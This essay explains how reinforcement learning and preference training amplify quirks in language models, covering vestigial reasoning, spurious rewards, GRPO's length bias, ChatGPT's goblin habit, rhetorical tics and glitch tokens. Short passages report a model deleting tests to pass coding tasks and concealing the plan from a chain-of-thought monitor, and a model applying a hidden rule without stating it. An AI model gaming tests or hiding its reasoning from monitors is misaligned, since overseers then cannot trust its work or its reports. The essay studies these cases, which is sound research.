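When two things always occur together, the reward cannot separate them, but the model will still come to rely on one or the other. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested which one a model relies on. Their experiment concerns cues in the prompt rather than habits in the output, but the ambiguity is the same. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews, each preceded by a rating. The reward favoured a positive continuation if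 the rating was above 6 out of 10 and a negative one otherwise. They also added the word "review" after the high ratings only, so the model could earn the full reward by attending to either cue.

After training, the researchers presented the two cues separately, and did the same for several other pairs. The model tended to rely on the cue it could detect more easily, whether or not it was the intended one. The researchers then added training prompts that contained the accidental cue without the intended one. With the ratings, the model learned to ignore the accidental cue in such prompts once they made up 5% of the training data. When the intended cue was the number of spaces, they had to make up 50%.

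GPT-2 is small and old, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs in which training had failed. Still, the result suggests that even an imperfect correlation between a habit and the reward can do harm. A few counterexamples among the rollouts may not be enough to keep training from strengthening a conspicuous habit.

### Reasoning left over from training

Caleb Biddulph applied this idea to chains of thought in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025). He now thinks much of the reasoning consists of patterns that happened to accompany reward at some point in training. He had previously assumed that reinforcement learning would make reasoning efficient, with every token serving a purpose.

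The main evidence is an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues, in which a model reads loan applications, writes its reasoning and recommends approval or rejection. The reward depends on a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. After training, the model follows the rule without mentioning it, and its reasoning discusses other things. Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give much the same answers without reasoning first. Arditi tested this by starting the model's reply with the marker that opens the recommendation, which left no room for reasoning.

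| Condition | Recommendations that followed the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| With reasoning | 99.5% |
| Without reasoning, original instructions | 73.6% |
| Without reasoning, instructions that asked only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial because the model gets most answers right without it. But removing the reasoning raised errors from one in 200 to about one in five or one in four. If half the applications deserved approval, guessing would score 50%, and the model without reasoning kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Biddulph attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had always reasoned first in training. The model did better with the less confusing of the two sets of instructions, which fits this explanation. Replacing the reasoning with unrelated text of the same length would also help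 show whether the model needs those particular words or just some text in that position.

Another result from the loan experiments is better evidence for the mechanism. Arditi and colleagues tried many hidden rules and counted how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute before and after training. Training tended to make the model mention the attribute more if mentioning it had correlated with right answers at the start, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones. For example, when the rule is "approve if net income is below zero", a model that brings up income usually treats a high income as a good sign and gets the answer wrong. The model does better in rollouts where it ignores income or gets distracted by the applicant's master's degree, so training strengthens the distraction, even though being distracted doesn't help the model apply the rule.

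The eight-rollout example suggests why such text would persist. Once the model can apply the rule without writing anything relevant, irrelevant reasoning appears in right and wrong rollouts alike, so training makes it neither much more nor much less likely. Biddulph expects the mixture of useful and useless text to stay roughly as it was when the model stopped improving.

Biddulph offers a more speculative reading of an experiment at OpenAI, where a model could cheat on programming tasks by deleting the tests. When only the outcome mattered, the model briefly stated this plan in its reasoning. When a monitor also penalized any mention of the plan, the model wrote a long attempt at the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph suggests that rollouts in which the model cheated without admitting it had usually started as honest attempts, so training reinforced the honest-looking part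 along with the cheating. Another possible explanation is that the model wrote the long attempt to mislead the monitor. Nobody has checked Biddulph's explanation against the intermediate stages of that training run.

Reinforcement can strengthen nonsense in the same way. Meta's report on CWM, a coding model released in 2025, describes gibberish that became more common in training after it had appeared in some successful rollouts. This was observed in a training run, not tested in a controlled comparison, so it is unclear whether the gibberish was correlated with success or appeared in those rollouts by chance.

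### What grows when the rewards are random

One way to rule out correlation is to assign rewards at random. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model with 7 billion weights. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards.

The model already had a habit of writing Python-like code in its working, although it could not run it. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. Answers with code were more often correct, so Shao and colleagues argue that the model improved by doing more of what it already did. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a helpful habit like this, often failed to improve.

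Upward and downward pushes from random rewards should cancel, and Shao and colleagues attribute their failure to do so to a safeguard called clipping. Clipping keeps any one batch of rollouts from changing the model too much. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout. With a typical setting, upward pushes stop counting once the probability has risen by 20%, and downward pushes stop counting once it has fallen by 20%.

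Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, work through two cases. For a token that starts at 50% probability, clipping sets limits at 40% and 60%, which balance each other. For a token that starts at 85%, the lower limit is 68%, but the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible to reach. Clipping therefore sometimes blocks downward pushes on this token but never upward ones, so on average its probability rises. This would make common tokens more common whatever the reward.

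Wu and colleagues agree that this bias exists but dispute what it amplified. They suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining, so they gave it only the first 60% of each problem.

| Test with the first 60% of each problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completed the problem word for word | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the right answer anyway | 53.6% | 2.4% |
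| Newer problems (LiveMathBench, May 2025): completed word for word | 0% | 0% |
| Newer problems: gave the right answer anyway | 2% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorized much of the test. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. True rewards steadily improved performance on these, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model. In their view, random rewards had mostly helped Qwen retrieve answers it already knew. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that this training switches the model from reasoning to recall.

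Part of the gain may also have come from formatting. Liu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its usual template and 69.0% with the bare question. This 18-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that training mostly raised the model to the score it already had without a template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have also questioned the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers.

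These objections concern the test scores more than the habit. Even if memory and formatting account for the 21 points, the model still went from writing code in two-thirds of its answers to writing it in nearly all of them. The two accounts may overlap, since Wu and colleagues think the code in Qwen's answers could come from published solutions in its pretraining data.

Chen and colleagues disputed the role of clipping. When they repeated the random-reward training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping can hardly have caused the improvement. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This comparison is less convincing because random rewards give the ordinary part a random sign, so it largely cancels over many updates,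 while a small consistent bias accumulates.

They did find that when Qwen was trained with random rewards, the variety of its output fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. This supports the part of Shao and colleagues' account that matters most for habits, since a model with less varied output is concentrating on what it already tends to do. Whether this helps depends on the habit. On harder problems, where Qwen's usual approach was often wrong, its accuracy fluctuated without improving.

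Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards can help any model that is already strong enough on the problems, not only one that has memorized them. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps of unclipped training, before its updates became unstable and its score collapsed. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen model that had probably seen the same test problems did not improve as much. But Chen and colleagues say that both the distilled Llama's base model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500, so this comparison does not rule out memorization either.

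In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Llama model gained from spurious rewards on two types of task although it almost never wrote code. On logic puzzles, true rewards made Qwen2.5-7B use code less, but random rewards did not significantly reduce its code use. An informative reward can evidently weaken an existing habit. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training at successive stages of an OLMo-2 model's development. Early versions barely improved with any reward. Later ones improved with true rewards, and some random-reward runs also reached high accuracy, but only in mid-training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) compares the rival explanations and leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

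### Habits that pretraining supplied

The arguments over Qwen are hard to settle because outsiders don't know what was in its pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* (2025) by training models from scratch on known mixtures of public data and then applying reinforcement learning. This amplified a pattern from pretraining, and each model converged on one dominant style of output. Models of different sizes settled on different styles even when pretrained on the same mixture.

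Some of the best-known mannerisms of reasoning models also seem to predate reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and many people thought this training had produced its "aha" moments. Liu and colleagues gave 500 maths problems to the pretrained model and found that its answers already contained "Aha" and "Wait". In one answer it wrote "*awkward silence*" and then said it was overthinking. Such remarks were more frequent in R1-Zero, but answers with them were not necessarily more accurate. Reinforcement learning therefore probably amplified an existing habit, and it is unclear how much of the increase was useful.

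### How a division lengthens wrong answers

Liu and colleagues found a clearer case of bias in GRPO itself. The algorithm adds up the pushes on an answer's tokens and then divides by the number of tokens. The derivation contains no such division. It changes how strongly training acts on each token:

| Answer | Push per token at 200 tokens | Push per token at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right (advantage +1) | +0.005 | +0.0005 |
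| Wrong (advantage −1) | −0.005 | −0.0005 |

Dividing the training signal by the length of the answer encourages short right answers more strongly than long ones and discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. A model that is getting a question wrong is therefore penalised less if it writes more. The division doesn't reward repetition directly, but repetition is an easy way to make an answer longer.

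Reasoning models' answers usually get longer during training, and developers often take this as a sign that the models are learning to think more deeply. To test how much GRPO's division by answer length contributes, Liu and colleagues removed it, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on school competition problems using each version. Answers got longer at first with both. With ordinary GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, but this later growth was much smaller with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on test problems substantially shorter without lowering accuracy. Because the two runs differed only in the formula, this is good evidence that the formula caused some of the extra length.

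The division by length appears to have been an accident. PPO's published formula doesn't include it, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five of the widely used PPO programs they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it makes no difference because every stretch of text has the same length.

The length bias is hard to classify. The checker never rewarded length, and no developer wanted long wrong answers, but length itself reduced the penalty for a wrong answer. The training program therefore selected *for* length, in Sober's sense, even though the long answers look like a byproduct if you read only the reward rule.

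Papers disagree about how much the bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also finds it and attributes much of it to learning from wrong answers, because a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the bias minor in GRPO, because the pushes from right and wrong answers roughly balance, but more serious in a variant called GSPO. The pushes balance because a group's advantages add up to zero. This would not prevent a model from learning to give short right answers and long wrong ones, the pattern Liu and colleagues predict.

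Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a single rollout's mannerisms unusual influence on hard questions. If only one of eight rollouts is right, its advantage is 2.6, compared with 1 when four are right. Any tic in that one correct answer is reinforced with a weight of 2.6, and it would have to appear in all seven wrong answers to be penalized as much.

### What holds useless habits back

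Developers have two common ways to restrain such changes. One is a penalty for departing from the starting model. Training then maximizes

$$J - \beta \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)}$$

where $p_{\text{start}}$ gives the starting model's probabilities and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model stutters 5% of the time at some point in its working. Raising this to 50% costs $0.83\beta$, and raising it to 95% costs $2.65\beta$. A stutter that earns nothing in return should therefore drift back towards 5%. The penalty is much weaker against a habit that is already common. Going from 65% to 90%, as Qwen's code did, costs only $0.17\beta$ if one treats the use of code as a single choice. The penalty also protects whatever tics the starting model had, since removing them is a departure too.

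Many reasoning models are trained without this protection. Liu and colleagues explain that developers introduced the penalty for training on human preferences, where the reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. A program that checks answers doesn't have this weakness, so developers often drop the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, which saves memory and computation and may improve results. Chen and colleagues also set $\beta$ to zero in their random-reward experiments.

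The other restraint is a length penalty, which deducts a little reward for each token. Its effect depends on how difficult the question is. Suppose a stutter lowers an answer's reward by 0.01. In the group where three stuttering answers are right and one is wrong, the net push falls only from +2 to +1.97. If all eight answers are right and four of them stutter, the group would have no effect without the penalty. With it, four answers receive 1 and four receive 0.99. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are again +1 and −1, and the net push on the stutter is −4. Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, would give a push of only −0.02.

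This calculation supports an objection a reader raised in the comments on Biddulph's essay. The reader doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if developers penalized length aggressively, rewarded only outcomes, and tested the model on the kind of problem it had trained on, because training should mostly eliminate tokens that don't help. The reader thought that the known examples involve either unfamiliar inputs or rewards that depend on the reasoning itself, and that models such as DeepSeek-R1 are long-winded because their training had no length penalty.

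Biddulph agrees that a length penalty would probably work. Even without one, a rollout that runs out of space gets no reward, and he suggests this is why OpenAI's test-deleting model left out words like "the" and "is". So the objection limits his claim more than it refutes it. Useless text can persist when nothing in training discourages it, which seems to have been the case in the loan experiment.

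Biddulph is nevertheless reluctant to recommend the length penalty, because a model trained to save tokens might learn to compress its reasoning into wording that people cannot follow. Others, however, have argued that a wordy chain of thought leaves more room to hide things. In the loan task, Biddulph expects that the penalty would eventually stop the model from writing any reasoning. He would consider that a loss, because even leftover reasoning gives some clue to what the model used to consider.

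## Case reports from released products

Companies rarely publish the rewards they train on, so when a chatbot picks up an odd habit, outsiders can usually only guess whether training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception, tracing ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures to one reward.

### The goblins

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, and the company was checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

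Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation traced most of them to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Choosing it added instructions to be playful, to enjoy the strangeness of the world and to avoid taking serious subjects too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

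A playful prompt alone could have this effect, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more about fantasy games. To see whether training also played a part, OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

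Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in topic but not in style. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI concludes that it unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors, but the reward may instead have favoured a style in which such metaphors are common. Rescoring a finished answer with "goblin" replaced by "glitch" would help to distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. Training would make the word more likely in either case, because the reward for a rollout applies to all its tokens.

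The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. In an invented example, mentions might have gone from 4% to 12% of answers with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.15% of answers without it. One would expect this if training had raised the network's score for "goblin" in every context, because adding 1.1 to a token's score multiplies its odds by $e^{1.1} \approx 3$, however likely the token was before.

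OpenAI believes that a feedback loop then spread the habit further:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more likely to write the word.

In the fourth step, the model is trained to produce the word itself, even if the word had only accompanied high scores until then. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were justified.

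OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 promptly began mentioning goblins less often. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. This is the best evidence in the case that the habit was in the weights and didn't depend on the prompt.

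OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Such an instruction hides the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

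All of this is OpenAI's own account. It gives percentages and graphs but not the number of answers they are based on, and nobody outside the company can inspect the reward. It also doesn't describe repeating a training run with only that reward removed. Because OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the data and withdrew the personality at about the same time, even a later model that never mentioned goblins would not show which change had worked. The audit and the parallel rise are good evidence that the reward contributed to the habit, but they don't show how much.

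If the reward did favour creature words as such, then training rewarded the goblins in Nerdy answers, though nobody intended it, and they were not a byproduct. The goblins in other answers would still be a byproduct, at least until they entered the fine-tuning data.

### Words that raters may like

The Nerdy reward belonged to a single feature, but training on human preferences affects nearly everything a chatbot writes. Researchers suspect that this training explains the overuse of "delve", "meticulous" and "intricate". According to a summary in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), Juzek and Ward's *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025) found no evidence that the architecture, decoding method or raw training text was responsible. Their comparison of models was consistent with an effect of human feedback, but they left the question open. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal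 Model?* (2026) mentions a follow-up study of a Llama model that links the overuse to human feedback more directly.

People have started using these words more too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which their use rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. Text written after 2022 therefore no longer reliably shows how people write without chatbots, which makes the cause harder to study. The next generation of models could also learn the same words from that text.

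Raters may not need to like a particular word for preference training to make a model's vocabulary narrower. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that feels familiar. Between two equally correct answers, raters tended to choose the one that a pretrained model considered more probable. Suppose that an answer's reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \log p_{\text{start}}(y)$ for being typical, where $p_{\text{start}}$ gives the probabilities before preference training. If training also penalises departures from the starting model with strength $\beta$, and the answers are equally good otherwise, the best the model can do is

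$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{start}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

This has the same form as a lower temperature. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. In the earlier example with four possible words after "The main reason is", the probability of the most likely word would rise from 50% to 68% without any change to the sampling settings. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers along with their probabilities, which produces more variety without retraining.

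A preference for typical text can turn a word's slight lead over its alternatives into a fixed habit, but it explains less well how an unusual word gains that lead. If "delve" was already the most likely word in some contexts before preference training, this mechanism would have amplified it. Something else must have made the word more common first if it was rare everywhere.

### "Not X but Y"

More recent complaints concern a pattern in which the writer rejects one idea to assert another, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." Three studies from 2026 measured such patterns and got different results.

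Boggia compared human writing in seven genres with short texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. In speeches, the models used the pattern 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people used it 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. The other five genres showed no significant difference. The human speeches are mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and Boggia acknowledges that neither significant result would survive a correction for running seven tests. Boggia attributes the overuse to promotional web text and human feedback, but calls the link to human feedback an inference from the work on single words, because the measurements include no model from before preference training.

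*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines the related phrase "rather than" in research papers on language processing. The phrase was about seven times as frequent in 1,821 papers from 2026 as in 4,744 papers from 2019. The plainer "instead of" became less common over the same period, so writers were not simply drawing more contrasts. Many of the recent papers were probably written with a chatbot's help, but nobody knows which passages it affected, so the researchers gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked them to write the rest. The table shows uses of "rather than" per 1,000 words in the models' first drafts.

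| Writer | From abstracts of 2019 | From abstracts of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference training | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The Claude and Tülu figures come from a smaller set of about 90 papers. GPT-4o, from 2024, hardly used the phrase, while the newer commercial models used it heavily even when the abstract came from 2019. The cause of the habit therefore seems to have entered commercial training fairly recently.

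*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Mandarin, with five commercial models using the equivalent of "not X, but Y" between 2.5 and 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts. The researchers also checked whether each use had a purpose. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the CPU without success, but mentioning the CPU adds nothing if no one had suspected it. Of 307 uses by the models, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, compared with a third of the human uses. The human figure comes from only 33 cases, and a language model supplied the labels, which the researchers then audited.

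### Do raters reward the pattern itself?

Public collections of preference judgments give some evidence that human raters favor answers containing "rather than". Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four collections, adjusting for length because raters prefer longer answers. In the two with human raters, containing the phrase multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.37 and 1.24. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with the phrase would win about 58% of the time in the first collection and 55% in the second. In the other two, language models did the judging, and their preference was weaker or absent.

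These figures can't show that raters liked the phrase, since answers that contain it may be better argued in general. The researchers therefore tested 424 sentences from real papers on four open reward models, which are trained on such judgments. Each model scored a sentence as written, then with the "rather than" clause deleted, then with that clause replaced by one of the same length that drew no contrast. The models scored the original above the shortened sentence in 76% to 89% of cases, and above the sentence with the substitute clause in 67% to 71%. Length therefore explained much of the difference, but some remained when length was equal. Each sentence had only one substitute, so the remaining difference could still come from what the clauses said.

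Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the order, from "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X". In answers that didn't need the correction, three of five reward models scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of cases, excluding ties. A fourth favored it less strongly, and the fifth favored the reversed order. Two language models acting as judges also tended to favor the original, and no more strongly when the context called for a correction than when it didn't. This is fairly direct evidence that some models used as raters reward the pattern for its form. If commercial reward models behave the same way, training unintentionally rewards the habit.

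The evidence from actual training is less clear. Ai2's Tülu 3 is useful here because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage. In the table above, "rather than" becomes slightly more common after preference training with the abstracts from 2019, but less common with those from 2026. But Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin pattern became more common in Tülu 3 during fine-tuning and again during preference training. The two studies differ in language, phrase and task. Zamaraeva and colleagues also had only about 20 uses from each stage, too few to rule out a modest rise.

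Some open models showed a rise, but it was far too small to explain the habit in commercial models. Ten of the 12 open models that Peng and colleagues tested used the pattern fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, well below the human rate of 0.94. The commercial models ranged from 2.4 to 8.7. Commercial training must therefore include something that these open recipes lack, possibly different preference data, longer training against a reward model, or a loop like the one OpenAI described, in which a model's own answers become its next training examples.

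Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from training models to seem honest and careful, since rejecting an exaggerated claim makes an answer look measured. The public dataset UltraFeedback allows a small test of this idea, because its makers assigned instructions to models at random. Telling a model to be honest raised its odds of using "rather than" by 15% compared with telling it to be helpful. This evidence is limited because the models date from 2023 and prompting a model to be honest differs from training it to be honest.

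They also plausibly explain why raters would not correct the habit. A rater sees one answer at a time, but the annoyance builds up over many. Two of the researchers, who didn't know where each sentence came from, found about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. If each use has a 10% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with eight of them has a 57% chance of annoying that reader at least once. The two researchers seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, so a list of bad examples would not help much in training.

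### Adverts in the vocabulary

Some odd output comes from a mismatch between a model's vocabulary and its training text, and has little to do with anyone's preferences. Developers build the vocabulary before training the model, usually with a program that starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. The merges depend only on frequency, so anything that the raw text repeats often enough can get its own token. If developers then train the model on different or cleaner text, that token may hardly ever appear in it.

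The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported in 2023 that GPT-3 models could not repeat it. One model answered "distribute" when asked to. Researchers call such tokens glitch tokens. The usual explanation is that the name appeared often in the text used to build the vocabulary but almost never in the text used to train the network.

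Since early 2026, fragments of Chinese gambling and pornography adverts have appeared in the output of OpenAI's models. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported finding them in messages and code from Codex. Another user posted a log from 20 February in which GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a string of plus and hash signs, an Armenian word and part of a lottery advert between a message in Japanese and a command that prints the date. This user saw such text only when the context was long, and did not see it when repeating the task with Codex 5.2.

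In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer reports that GPT-5.2, when it was supposed to call a function, wrote the function's name followed by the names of gambling sites, then repeated the function's name alone until the developer restarted the server. The developer could no longer reproduce the problem after removing two settings, one of which limited tool calls to zero and so conflicted with asking for a call. *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls* describes a similar problem with GPT-5.4, and *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes one with scheduled tasks.

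Ordinary users began to notice in August, when the fragments appeared in the titles ChatGPT gives conversations. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 gives the fullest account in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling adverts in its titles?"). One title about Sisyphus and happiness ended with "entertainment supervisor". Another contained what looks like the model's own working, including a reminder to use one to four words of Chinese. By September the fragments were rarer in titles and had almost vanished from answers.

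OpenAI has said very little. Its support account on the forum confirmed that it could see the Chinese characters and asked users for more examples. According to 爱范儿, support staff wrote on 25 July that they knew of the problem and expected future model updates to fix it. OpenAI gave no cause in either statement, so every explanation so far is an outsider's inference.

爱范儿 suggests that the model writing the titles sometimes fails to stop and then continues with whatever is probable. It also blames the vocabulary that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in May 2024. Adverts repeat the same phrases across many websites, so the merging program gave many of these phrases their own tokens. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), which the article cites, found that 96 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens relate to gambling, pornography or pirated films. 爱范儿 supposes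 that OpenAI removed such adverts before training the network, and that the network therefore treats these tokens as meaningless and outputs them when producing gibberish.

The vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because it had been in use for well over a year before the reports began. Something in the newer models or the software around them must have changed. A failure to stop fits the logs quite well, because the fragments tend to appear where a message should end or a tool call should begin, and in both places the model has to write a special control token. The plus and hash signs from the Japanese log also appeared at the end of a ChatGPT title.

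The claim that the network hardly ever saw the adverts is harder to accept. Training lowers the score of every token other than the one that came next, so a token that never comes next should become very improbable. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* suggests instead that the adverts were common in pretraining and absent from the later stages. In a public collection of web text, the researchers found one lottery phrase 67 times on a Chinese news site, mostly at the top and bottom of the page. A network trained on such pages would learn that one advert tends to follow another without learning much else about them. This fits the logs better, since the adverts there come in long runs. But one website is a very small sample, and outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's pretraining data.

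People on the forum have also suggested polluted fine-tuning data, faulty character encoding in customers' programs, and secret advertising tests. Nobody has offered evidence for any of these. A commenter in *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* claims that Gemini and other companies' models have the same problem, while 爱范儿 claims that models with clean vocabularies never do. Neither gives examples.

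### DeepSeek's stray character and Gemini's self-reproach

In August 2025, programmers using DeepSeek V3.1 found the character 极 ("extreme") in the middle of code, where it could stop a program from running. It is an everyday Chinese character, so it is very unlikely to be a glitch token. Users suspected contaminated fine-tuning data, or text that DeepSeek had taken from another model. In its notes for the next version, V3.1-Terminus, DeepSeek promised less mixing of Chinese and English and no more random characters, but did not give a cause.

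The same month, Google's Gemini failed to fix a user's program and began to berate itself, writing "I am a disgrace" dozens of times. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind called this an infinite looping bug that the company was working to fix. Self-reinforcement would explain why Gemini kept repeating the sentence after writing it a few times, but not why it wrote it in the first place. Some readers guessed that the model had learned the tone from frustrated programmers online, which is possible, but nobody has tested it.

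### Goblins in the laboratory

OpenAI's investigation did not isolate a cause the way an experiment can. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on answers that always contained the word "goblin". They ran the training separately under each of 15 system prompts, then tested each resulting model under the other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. With some other training prompts, it stayed mostly limited to the prompt used in training.

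The researchers subtracted the average goblin rate under the other prompts from the rate under the training prompt. This gap tended to be larger when the training prompt had put the network in a state further from its default. The correlation between that distance and the gap, averaged over goblins and three other habits, was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. To test whether the distance caused the gap, the researchers first used unrelated web text to train a model to answer under a playful prompt as it would by default, and then taught it the habit. This reduced the gap from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points for goblins and from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery.

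On this account, a distinctive personality like Nerdy should keep a habit fairly contained. That can be consistent with OpenAI's finding that goblins spread, because OpenAI measured proportions. In the invented example, mentions rise from 4% to 12% with Nerdy and from 0.05% to 0.15% without it. Both rates triple, so the habit has spread in OpenAI's sense, but it can still be narrow in Zhao and colleagues' sense because the gap between the rates grows from about 4 percentage points to about 12.

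Their experiment also leaves out much of what made the original case interesting. Every training example contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward only favoured them, and one model's answers did not train the next. Released products go through many stages of training, and their habits reveal interactions between stages that a single fine-tuning run does not include. They also show habits that few researchers would have thought to look for, such as mentioning pigeons or writing lottery adverts in place of a function call.

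Case reports are biased toward habits that people notice, such as the overuse of "goblin", a funny word that is easy to search for. Measuring the overuse of "rather than" took two readers and thousands of papers, and users might never report a habit with no distinctive wording on a forum.

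## Transcripts of strange words in models' reasoning

Users seldom discuss some habits on forums because they occur in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which OpenAI normally hides from users. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a paper with excerpts from the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. In one excerpt, o3 writes about whether its testers will rely only on their tests, then continues with "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Another contains "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Sometimes o3 repeated a few such words more than ten times before returning to ordinary sentences.

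The same words appear in o3's reasoning about chemistry problems. Partway through a question about a ring-shaped molecule, it wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted" and, a few lines later, "Let's marinade."

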